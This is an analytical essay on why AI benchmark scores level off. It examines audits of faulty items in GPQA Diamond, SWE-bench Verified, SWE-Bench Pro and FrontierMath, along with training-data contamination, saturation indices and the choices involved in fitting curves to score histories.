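GPQA Diamond can be used to check such estimates, because its creators measured how often experts agreed with the key and models have since come close to full marks. In a post published by NYU, GPQA's lead author explains that experts gave the keyed answer 65% of the time on the full set of questions collected. In a quarter of the remaining cases, the experts' comments showed they had made a mistake. Counting these cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%, so up to 26% of the collected questions might be faulty.

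The Diamond set should have a much smaller share of faulty questions. It includes a question only if both experts chose the keyed answer, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. Some faulty questions could still be included if experts chose a wrong keyed answer by accident. The post therefore estimates that between 74% and 100% of the questions are sound, with a best guess near the top of that range.

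A rough calculation supports the guess. Suppose 26% of the collected questions were faulty, and experts matched the key on those only by chance, a quarter of the time. To reach 65% overall, they must have answered 79% of the sound questions correctly. Both experts would then match the key on 6% of the faulty questions and 62% of the sound ones. Faulty questions would make up about 3% of those that passed, or seven in a set of 198. The true number could be higher, because experts may share a writer's misconception.

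Scores have since risen well above the bottom of the range. In tests by Vals AI, o1 scored 73.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning, scored 75.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later reached 95.5%, and GPT-6 Astra holds the current record, with 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' tests. If a quarter of the Diamond questions had been faulty in unpredictable ways, scores this high would have been almost impossible without memorised answers.

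However, they do not show that nearly all the questions are sound. If GPT-6 Astra made no real mistakes and matched faulty answer keys a quarter of the time, its score would imply that about 5% of the questions are faulty. If it matched them four-fifths of the time, as models did on GSM8K, its score would imply that 18% are faulty.

The post recommends treating expert agreement as the ceiling, and interpreting gains beyond it as a growing ability to predict question writers' mistakes. One GPQA question about quantum physics contains at least two errors, but a physicist told the lead author that the answer marked correct was still recognisable because it satisfied certain mathematical conditions. A strong model could recognise it in the same way. It could also have seen the answers during training, which would raise its score on both sound and faulty questions.

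Direct checks of the Diamond set have found few wrong keys so far. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) examined three suspicious questions by hand. One probably had a wrong key, one was ambiguous and one listed the same wrong option twice. Checking only three questions gives a minimum number of faults, not a rate for the whole set.

GPT-6 Astra got about seven of the 198 questions wrong, two fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If both models lost points on the same four faulty questions, Gemini made about five real errors and GPT-6 Astra about three, or 40% fewer. But the standard error of a single run at this level is about 1.4 percentage points, or nearly three questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

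## Audits of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and FrontierMath

On GPQA Diamond, faulty questions lowered the best model's score by at most four points. On three harder benchmarks, auditors found faults in a sixth to two-fifths of the items. That many faults could make scores plateau well below 100%, depending on how often models are still marked correct on faulty items.

### SWE-bench Verified

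Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the issue description and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. Its solution is then run against two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the other checks that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model isn't shown the tests, and a task counts as solved only if all of them pass.

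According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test was responsible for the slow rise, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

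The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). OpenAI had picked tasks that models often failed, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The other 362 tasks must be solvable, since o3 solved them consistently. Therefore 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%, are faulty, and a model that fails all of them can score at most 83.6%.

Most of the faults were in the tests:

- Narrow tests, in 49 tasks, require details that the description leaves open. One task asks for a diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a working solution with a different function name fails.
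- Wide tests, in 26 tasks, check for things that the description doesn't ask for. One task describes a missing solution in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The original programmer had fixed three separate issues at once, and the tests cover all three.

The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

Later models scored above the 84% ceiling that had at first seemed to explain the slowdown. The best model had been within three points of that ceiling, and the frontier had risen from 90% to 97% of the points available on sound tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 80.8%, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months later, scored 93.9%, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*. In June, Anthropic reported 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos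 5*.

Fable 5 scored 95.0%, so it failed only 25 tasks. Even if all 25 were among the 82 faulty ones, it passed the other 57, or 70%. The audit correctly found that the tests for these tasks were unfair, but strong models could still pass most of them.

The jump from 80.8% to 93.9% is 1.3 units on the logit scale, almost four times the gain over the previous six months of slow progress. The LessWrong commenter had a method for converting SWE-bench scores into time horizons but had never published the results, because the benchmark seemed to saturate at an unknown level well below 100%. The method gave horizons of 6 hours for Opus 4.6 and 34 hours for Mythos Preview. Near the top of a benchmark, such conversions depend heavily on the assumed ceiling.

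### Remembering the answer

A model can score above a benchmark's ceiling through contamination, the presence of the benchmark's items or answers in its training data. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to it because the projects and the original fixes are public. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) point out that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django.

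OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors had judged almost impossible. In a Django task, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the remark that Django had perhaps added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, so a flawless model that also passed 31 faulty tasks would score about 90% instead of 84%.

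To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 knew the solution and could change its approach after each reply. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their fixes:

- GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one description, wrote out the exact fix.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word.
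- Gemini 3 Flash got only a task's ID and recalled the precise change to a rule for valid usernames.

A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how often they relied on memory in ordinary test runs.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview had memorized its solutions. According to *SWE-bench*, a page of notes on the model's system card (the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model), a Claude model estimated the probability that each solution came from memory. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. *Section 6*, a companion page, reports that Mythos Preview's results held up at every threshold Anthropic used to filter out suspicious solutions.

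Copied fixes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole jump to 93.9%. But the check is worse at detecting small hints. A model that remembers the name `edit_only` and writes the rest of the code itself can pass the hidden test without copying much. A strong model might also guess some names from the conventions of the surrounding code. Memory probably accounts for some of the points above 84%, but the published evidence doesn't show how many.

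### SWE-Bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation later in the year, after a similar audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then ran the flagged tasks' tests and searched their code, and a researcher decided whether each task was broken. OpenAI counted 200 broken tasks this way, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with five engineers per task, and counted 249 as broken, or 34.1%.

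A model that failed every broken task could score at most 73% by the agents' count and 66% by the engineers'. Fable 5 scored 80.3%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. It therefore passed about 587 tasks and failed about 144. Even if all its failures were among the 249 tasks that the engineers considered broken, it passed at least 105 of them. If it failed 5% of the sound tasks, it passed about 129 of the broken ones, or more than half.

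This is possible partly because some faults raise scores. Overly strict tests and missing requirements make correct solutions fail, but low-coverage tests check too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents chose it for 4.1%. By the engineers' figures, a model that passed all 69 of these and every sound task would score 75%. To reach 80.3%, Fable 5 still had to pass at least 36 of the other 180 broken tasks.

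On those tasks, a model has to meet requirements that the description omits or contradicts, which it can sometimes do by guessing. If a missing detail has two plausible versions, such as whether a function returns an empty list or nothing, a random guess between them is right half the time, and familiarity with similar projects improves the odds. Memory may also help, but OpenAI had earlier found fewer and milder signs of contamination on SWE-Bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

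Lax tests also affect SWE-bench Verified. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed AI-written pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a project's code. The maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, would have rejected many that passed the tests. A score of 95% can therefore include many solutions that the original projects would not have accepted. On both programming benchmarks, overly strict tests lower scores and lax ones raise them, so a count of faulty tasks isn't enough to tell whether scores are too high or too low overall.

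OpenAI had a competitive interest in discrediting SWE-Bench Pro. The programmer Simon Willison noted that it published the audit the day before it released GPT-5.6, and suggested that the new model's results might explain the timing. Its largest version, Sol, scored 64.6%, against 80% for Fable 5. The faults are still real, and OpenAI had described many of the same kinds in SWE-bench Verified months earlier. But someone who looked only at OpenAI's models could easily have misread the curve and thought Sol was at the limit of the test, because 64.6% is just below the 66% ceiling implied by the engineers' count. Fable 5 was already 15 points higher.

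### FrontierMath

Guessing is much harder on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. A model must submit a large number or a complicated mathematical object, which a program compares with the reference answer. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson announced the benchmark in *FrontierMath* (2024) and put the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics below 1%. So if the reference answer is wrong, even a perfect model will almost always lose the point.

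Epoch AI long believed that few FrontierMath problems had errors. Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) gave an original error rate estimate of 7% but used 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

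Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath on 12 June, after people had checked the flagged problems. The changelog of *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. The update affected 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, the main set, and 19 of the 50 research-level problems in Tier 4.

The best scores on the old version of FrontierMath stayed below the ceilings that these numbers imply, unlike the best scores on the programming benchmarks. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52.4% on Tiers 1–3 and 39.6% on Tier 4.

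| Benchmark | Faulty items | Ceiling if a model fails them all | Score of a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16% | 84% | 95.0% (Claude Fable 5) |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 27–34% | 66–73% | 80.3% (Claude Fable 5) |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, old version | 43% | 57% | 52.4% (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, old version | 38% | 62% | 39.6% (GPT-5.5 Pro) |

Progress on the old Tier 4 had also started to look slow. GPT-5.2 Pro had raised the record from 19% to 31%, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.4 Pro then reached 38%, and GPT-5.5 Pro solved only one more problem.

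The errors also affect how to interpret an October 2025 experiment in which Epoch AI tried to estimate how many Tiers 1–3 problems the models of the time could solve, even unreliably. GPT-5 solved 29% in a single run and 46% in at least one of 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Ten randomly chosen unsolved problems remained unsolved after 100 more attempts each. Across all models and runs, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. Epoch AI guessed that this figure would level off below 70%, and that about 10% of the problems were faulty and the other 20% too hard.

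With 43% of the problems faulty, many of those that looked too hard probably had a wrong answer or an error in the question. The share of problems solved at least once, 57%, equals the share that Epoch AI later left unchanged. This must be partly a coincidence, since otherwise the models of 2025 had together solved every sound problem and no faulty one. More likely, they had solved some of the faulty problems, perhaps by inferring what the writer meant, which would put the old version's real ceiling somewhat above 57%.

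### The same models on both versions

Two models, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.5, have scores on both the old and the corrected Tier 4 problems. GPT-5 Pro's score on the old problems comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.5's comes from OpenAI. The scores on the corrected problems (version 2) come from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, and from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

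| Model | Old Tier 4 | Tier 4, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 of 48) | 19.5% (8 of 41) |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | about 75% (31 of 41) |

The stronger model gained about 40 points and the weaker one about 7, which is expected because faulty items lower the scores of strong models more. The new curve is therefore both higher and steeper than the old one. On the logit scale, the gap between the two models grew from 1.3 to 2.5 units, so the old version measured only about half of the progress from the weaker model to the stronger one.

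The corrections cannot explain all of GPT-5.5's gain. Epoch AI corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all 12 before and solved all 12 afterwards, and none of its 17 earlier successes had been removed, it would have solved only 29. The remaining gain of at least two problems must come from luck or from different settings, such as the maximum reasoning effort that Epoch AI used for version 2.

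Dividing the old scores by the implied ceiling of 62% would not have reliably predicted the new scores. The method gives 20% for GPT-5 Pro, which is almost exactly right, but 57% for GPT-5.5, which is about 18 points too low.

Scores on version 2 of Tier 4 rose quickly. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% in June, GPT-6 Astra 97.6% at the end of August and GPT-6.1 Sol 100% a month later. Because the answers are so hard to guess, a perfect score is strong evidence that no fatal errors remain. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 old private problems and their solutions, which makes its models' scores harder to interpret. However, Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of those it didn't, a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthropic had no such access,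 and its Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95% on version 2.

### Breaks in the record

Scores on a corrected test should be plotted as a new curve. Joining the old Tier 4 record of 39.6% from April 2026 to Fable 5's 88% from June would show a rise of 48 points in two months. On version 2 alone, the gap between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 is 13 points, so most of that rise would come from the repairs to the test.

To connect the two curves, testers have to score older models on the corrected items. How much work this takes depends on the fault. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI repaired in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI could regrade the answers it had stored, and GPT-5 Pro was among the models that gained a point. The other had an error in the question, so models had to answer it again, and Epoch AI reran only those that had scored above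 10%.

For version 2, Epoch AI retested a selection of notable older models, according to messages reposted in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The early part of the new curve therefore has fewer points than that of the old one. The frontier score is the highest score to date, so leaving out a model that once held the record makes the next jump look bigger and later than it was.

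Changes in how models are tested can make earlier and later scores hard to compare, even if every item stays the same. In November 2025 Epoch AI increased tenfold the amount of text that models could process on each FrontierMath problem, because models kept reaching the limit. GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 with the old limit and 29% in a run with the new one. In February 2026 a major upgrade to Epoch AI's testing software significantly raised scores on SWE-bench Verified. The default chart on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now shows only results from after the upgrade, and the page labels the benchmark "Flawed".

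### Why the errors came to light late

For both SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, the estimated share of faulty items rose as the models improved. In June 2025 Brand and Denain estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were faulty. They checked 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five best systems could solve and found 14 invalid. OpenAI's count of 82 faulty tasks puts the share at 16% or more. For FrontierMath, the estimate rose from 5–10% to 42%.

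Part of the difference comes from more thorough checking and stricter definitions of a fault, but better models also make faults easier to find. When FrontierMath appeared, the best models solved less than 2% of the problems, so a wrong answer was no reason to suspect the reference answer. Once models solve most sound problems, a confident answer that differs from the reference is worth checking. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI found that one of its public problems was worded incorrectly and that several models had correctly answered the question as written. Models can also check problems themselves, as they did in the reviews of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI writes that models can now inspect tasks and tests on a scale that used to be too expensive.

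Error rates estimated while scores are low are therefore likely to be too low, and the corrections tend to arrive just as the curve reaches its upper part. In October 2025, Epoch AI projected that the best score on FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored only 52.4% on the old version in April, and 70% may not have been possible on that version. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) of 12 June reports that Fable 5 scored 87% on version 2.

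## Telling a full benchmark from stalled models

Scores on the old version of FrontierMath were levelling off largely because many of its problems were faulty. The curve would have looked much the same if the models had stopped getting better at mathematics.

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* gives three possible reasons for a long halt in a benchmark's record. Technological stagnation means models have stopped getting better at the task. Research intensity stagnation means researchers have lost interest in the benchmark. Saturation means the score has reached the benchmark's ceiling. All three produce the same curve, so the study puts them in one category. Its example of this category is UCF101, a test of recognising human actions in videos.

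A fourth possibility is that the ceiling is still some way off, but the remaining items are all very hard. Models then keep improving without gaining points until they are good enough to solve the next group.

### When nobody is testing

Lost interest is the easiest cause to check because it shows up as missing results. Of the 3,765 benchmarks in that study, only 51% had results from three or more dates. The study calls a benchmark disbanded if it has no results from a given year onwards. This label is least reliable for recent years, since a benchmark without results this year may get some next year.

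Developers also stop reporting scores on old tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of competition problems. It warns that the missing scores don't prove the two tests are saturated, because a developer may leave out a benchmark to save money or to make a model look better.

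A record can also stay flat because testers have stopped running the benchmark. Vals AI no longer runs GPQA Diamond, so the record in its table will not change however good later models are, and Artificial Analysis has already measured a higher score. Anyone interpreting a flat line therefore needs to check first whether the newest leading models have been tested.

It also helps to check that the models were run on the same tasks. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 16 do not work reliably on its computers. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, while Anthropic's later releases used all 500. A model that solved all 484 tasks and none of the other 16 would score 3.2 points lower on the full set. The real effect is probably much smaller, since models had solved 11 of the 16 in other tests, but near the ceiling even a one-point difference can look like progress.

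### The saturation index

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a measure of saturation. It calls a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to the ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnated.

The index compares the gap between the best score, s1, and the fifth-best, s5, with the noise in that gap:

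R = (s1 − s5) / SE

SE = √((s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / √n)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here n is the number of items. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and close to 0 when the gap is large. The paper counts values of 0.7 or more as high saturation. An ordinary standard error would divide by n, but the paper divides by √n to keep very large test sets from dominating the results. It therefore treats the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond as if there were about 14.

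The top three scores on GPQA Diamond in Vals AI's table are 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. If the third-place score stands in for the fifth, the index is 0.99. Even the gap of about five points between first and 25th place gives an index of 0.76. With an ordinary standard error, the index would still be 0.89 for the top three but would drop to 0.02 for the top 25.

The choice of √n therefore strongly affects which benchmarks count as saturated. When the researchers used n instead, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five.

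A more serious problem is that the formula leaves out the second half of the definition, the distance to the ceiling, because the paper uses the best score so far as its estimate of the ceiling. On a benchmark with 400 items, a best score of 97% and a fifth-best of 94% give an index of 0.81. Scores of 40% and 37% leave far more room for improvement but give a higher index, 0.96, because scores near the middle are noisier. The paper acknowledges that a tight cluster at a low score is a sign of stagnation, so the index can show that a benchmark no longer separates the best models, but not why.

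The researchers applied the index to 60 text benchmarks, most of them widely used in developers' reports, and found high saturation in 29. The share with high saturation rose from 43% among benchmarks less than two years old to 55% among those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but when they analyzed all the factors together, age and size were the most consistent predictors. Older benchmarks were more saturated and larger ones less so.

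The finding about size partly follows from the formula. If the benchmark with scores of 97% and 94% had 10,000 items instead of 400, its index would be 0.35 instead of 0.81. The finding is still useful in practice, because a larger test can separate models whose scores are closer together.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* found that keeping the test items private made no measurable difference. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private (eight in another copy of the paper), which is too few to conclude that privacy doesn't help.

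Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. GPQA fits this pattern. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a speaker estimates that it lasted about two years, from late 2023 to the winter of 2025, even though reasoning models arrived during that time. Its questions were expensive to make because several experts had to review each one. Questions from experts may last longer simply because they are harder, but the study did not measure difficulty separately.

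### How much a score reveals at each height

A benchmark works like a sensor that is most precise in the middle of its range, where the score responds most to a change in capability. If p is the score and α the slope of the benchmark, then

uncertainty in capability = noise in the score / (α·p(1 − p))

On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the uncertainty grows from ±0.75 ECI points at a score of 50% to about ±4 at 95%, because p(1 − p), where p is the score, falls from 0.25 to 0.0475.

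Scores scatter less near the ends of the curve than in the middle, but these numbers are based on equal noise at every score. The noise estimate is an average over the whole curve, so ±4 is probably too large and ±0.75 too small. The second row of the table shows the results if the noise has the same value at 50% but shrinks towards the top as it does in random sampling.

| Score | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 98% |
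|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty in ECI points, constant noise | 0.75 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 9.6 |
| Uncertainty in ECI points, shrinking noise | 0.75 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |

At the past year's rate of 22 ECI points a year, an uncertainty of 9.6 points equals about five months of progress, and one of 2.7 points equals about six weeks. Two models released a few months apart could therefore get the same score near the top, even if the second was clearly more capable. The method also assumes a ceiling of 100%. That seems right for the corrected FrontierMath problems, since a model has solved them all. On a test with an unknown ceiling, the uncertainty near the top can be much larger.

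Precision falls because the individual items become less informative. Under the one-parameter formula, the information an item gives about capability is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of solving it. An item that a model solves 99% of the time gives a twenty-fifth as much information as one it solves half the time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that easy items stop being informative first, so the useful part of a test shrinks as models improve. *MMGist* (2026) tested twelve models on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text, and the models' average accuracy was above 90% on almost half of the items.

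### Which items the best models fail

Once the newest models have been tested under the same conditions, three further checks help to separate the remaining causes:

| Cause of the plateau | Items the best models fail | Score after removing faulty items | Harder tests of the same skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling reached | mostly the same, and faulty | close to 100% | still rising |
| Only very hard items left | mostly the same, but sound | still below 100% | usually still rising |
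| Models have stalled | sound, including some of medium difficulty | still well below 100% | flat as well |

If two models each failed a random 25 of 500 items, they would share only one or two failures on average. A much larger overlap means something about the items is causing the failures. The items could be faulty or really difficult, so someone has to read them to tell which.

Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues (2026), in *BioEVAL*, had experts from 17 research groups review 40 questions from a set of 380 multiple-choice questions on bioengineering. Half were the 20 questions that the fewest models had answered correctly (at most three of 21), and the other half were questions that every model had got right. The experts didn't know which were which. They recommended changing or removing 16 of the hard questions but only 5 of the easy ones. Their most common complaints about the hard questions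 included ambiguous wording, unclear superlatives such as "least important" and more than one defensible answer.

Most of the shared failures therefore involved questions that needed repair. *MMGist* calls such items pseudo-hard. But the experts found nothing wrong with four of the 20 hard questions, so the models also shared some real weaknesses. The five easy questions that needed changes show that a question can be flawed even if every model gives the expected answer.

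When the best models fail different items, the benchmark's ceiling is probably higher than any of their scores. On FrontierMath in 2025, all models and runs together had solved about twice as many problems as GPT-5 did in a single run. A better or more reliable model could therefore still have scored higher, even though many of the test's problems were faulty.

### Scores on cleaned items

If faulty questions are holding the score down, removing them should bring the best models close to 100%, as it nearly did for MMLU's virology questions. If the score barely moves, the remaining errors are real mistakes by the models, as Vendrow and colleagues found for most errors on MMLU's high-school mathematics questions.

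Cleaning up a benchmark can also change how models rank. According to Truong and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on the original GSM8K but second on the revised version. Someone who saw only the original scores could have thought that a newer, stronger model had brought no progress.

This check is fair only if reviewers choose the faulty questions without using the models' answers. Ye and colleagues hid the answers from their reviewers, but they had used those answers to pick the 40 questions for review. After they removed the 21 flagged questions, the best model scored 90%. If it had failed all 16 flagged hard questions and passed the 5 easy ones, its score before the removal would have been 86%. Removing 16 questions that nearly every model failed raises the score whether or not the questions are faulty. Reviewing a random sample of all the questions would avoid this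 problem.

### Harder tests of the same skill

When scores on a benchmark level off, a harder benchmark of the same skill can show whether models are still improving. The six months before February 2026 are a good test case, because the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only six points, or 0.35 on the logit scale.

The leading score on SWE-Bench Pro was 23.3% around October 2025. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 53.4%, according to *SWE-bench*. That is a gain of 30 points, or 1.3 log-odds units, in about four months. Some of the gain may come from better testing software, but a rise this large is hard to explain if models' programming ability had stopped improving.

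Faulty tasks could explain much of the difference. Dividing the SWE-bench Verified scores by 83.6%, the ceiling implied by OpenAI's audit, raises the gain from 0.35 to 1.25 units, almost the same as on SWE-Bench Pro. But models later scored well above 83.6%, so this correction is probably too strong. With a ceiling of 90%, the gain would be 0.58 units.

The next big jump also appeared on several tests. Between Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the score rose by 13 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24 on SWE-Bench Pro and 32 on a version with screenshots and design mock-ups. On the logit scale, the gains are similar: 1.3, 1.1 and 1.4 units. That similarity makes it less likely that Mythos Preview's gain on SWE-bench Verified came mainly from memorized tasks.

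A harder test is useful for this check only if it measures the same skill and models already score clearly above its floor. If developers train specifically for that test, scores on it can rise even if the general skill does not improve.

### A drawn-out upper half

The last check compares how long the frontier score takes to rise from 20% to 50% with how long it takes to rise from 50% to 80%. The two times are equal if capability grows steadily, difficulty is spread symmetrically and the ceiling is 100%. If capability growth slows partway, the second rise takes longer.

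An analyst on an internet forum proposed using the shape of a benchmark's score curve to detect changes in the pace of AI progress. Task lengths in SWE-bench Verified seemed to follow a log-normal distribution, so if models' time horizons doubled steadily, their scores should trace a symmetric S over time. The analyst fitted logistic and normal curves with a free asymptote to scores from four rankings, and all the fits levelled off below 80%. The analyst thought it implausible that more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, and concluded that progress was probably slowing. One suggested reason was that developers were no longer scaling up training compute as quickly and were getting less and less out of reinforcement learning.

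This interpretation did not hold up. The record on SWE-bench Verified later rose to 95.0%, scores on SWE-Bench Pro kept climbing and the ECI frontier rose faster than before. The analyst was right to doubt that a fifth of the tasks were impossible, since OpenAI's audit put the share of faulty tasks at about 16%. But a smaller share of faulty tasks can still stretch the upper half of a curve considerably:

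| Situation | Time from 50% to 80%, divided by time from 20% to 50% |
|---|---|
| Steady progress, ceiling of 100% | 1.0 |
| Steady progress, ceiling of 90% | 1.3 |
| Steady progress, ceiling of 84% | 1.7 |
| Steady progress, Gompertz curve | 1.3 |
| Progress half as fast above 50%, ceiling of 100% | 2.0 |
| Progress twice as fast above 50%, ceiling of 84% | 0.8 |

A ceiling of 84% looks almost like a halving of the pace of progress. A naturally lopsided curve has a smaller effect in the same direction. The last row shows the opposite error, where a speed-up hides a low ceiling. The shape of the curve's upper half is therefore weak evidence about the models unless an audit has established the ceiling.

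The analyst recognised that the signal from one benchmark would be weak and suggested combining several. Combining them would reduce the noise, but progress would still look slower than it is, because faulty items stretch the upper half of almost every benchmark's curve.

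## Fitting a curve to one benchmark's history

The forum analyst's curves for SWE-bench Verified all levelled off below 80%, but the record later reached 95%. The analyst had estimated the asymptote from the data. Anyone fitting a curve has to choose how to set the asymptote, which scores to include, which formula to use and how much noise to expect in each score.

### Which scores to include

A curve fitted to all models describes the typical model tested. Epoch AI measured GPQA Diamond scores from 6%, for Yi-1.5-34B, to 56%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, among models released between May and July 2024. If a tester adds more small models, the curve drops even though the best models have not changed. A progress curve therefore uses only the best models at each date.

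Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, count a model as part of the frontier if no earlier model scored higher. They use only these models when they fit a benchmark's scores against release date. When they fit scores against a measure of general capability, they expect weak and strong models to lie on the same curve, so they use all the models and have many more data points.

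There are several ways to turn the frontier into data. Epoch AI tried four in its study of whether AI progress had sped up:

- only models that beat every earlier model
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record
- the current record on every single day
- daily values on straight lines drawn between the records

The daily versions give more weight to records that stood for a long time. On the GPQA Diamond series used below, Claude 2's score would count 118 times and o3-mini's 25 times. The daily versions also turn 13 scores into 757, so any standard formula would greatly understate the uncertainty. Epoch AI's main conclusions were the same with all four methods, but conclusions from one benchmark's short history may be less robust.

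Mixing scores from different test set-ups adds another source of error. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI's pages list GPQA Diamond scores of 55%, 58% and 60%, while Anthropic reported 65%. The gaps can be much larger on benchmarks where models work as agents. Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with simple software around the model, while the best public system built on it scored 62.2%. A series that switched between the two would jump by about 29 points without a new model.

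Using a single tester with fixed settings avoids such jumps, but the scores can be lower than what the best systems achieve. Pimpale and colleagues therefore fitted two curves, one to their own tests and one to all available results.

### Which curve to fit

The table lists the curves usually considered. In the formulas, s is the score as a fraction, t is time, and the other letters are numbers to fix in advance or estimate from the data.

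| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | s = a + bt | the same gain in points every month |
| Exponential | s = A·exp(bt) | the same percentage growth every month |
| Log of the error rate | ln(1 − s) = a − bt | the share of wrong answers shrinks by the same percentage every month |
| Logistic, two parameters | s = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))) | a symmetric S from 0% to 100% |
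| Logistic, three parameters | s = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))) | the same, with an unknown ceiling L |
| Logistic, four parameters | s = c + (L − c) / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))) | the same, with an unknown floor c as well |
| Gompertz | s = L·exp(−exp(−k(t − t0))) | a lopsided S that rises fastest at 37% of L |
| Normal cumulative curve | s = L·Φ((t − t0)/τ) | a symmetric S that gets close to its ends sooner than the logistic |

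The Gompertz and normal curves can have a floor too, added in the same way as for the logistic.

People call several of these relationships "log-linear", which causes confusion. The term can mean at least four things:

- The logarithm of the score rises in a straight line over time. This is the exponential curve.
- The logarithm of the error rate falls in a straight line over time.
- The log-odds, or logit, of the score rises in a straight line over time. This is the two-parameter logistic.
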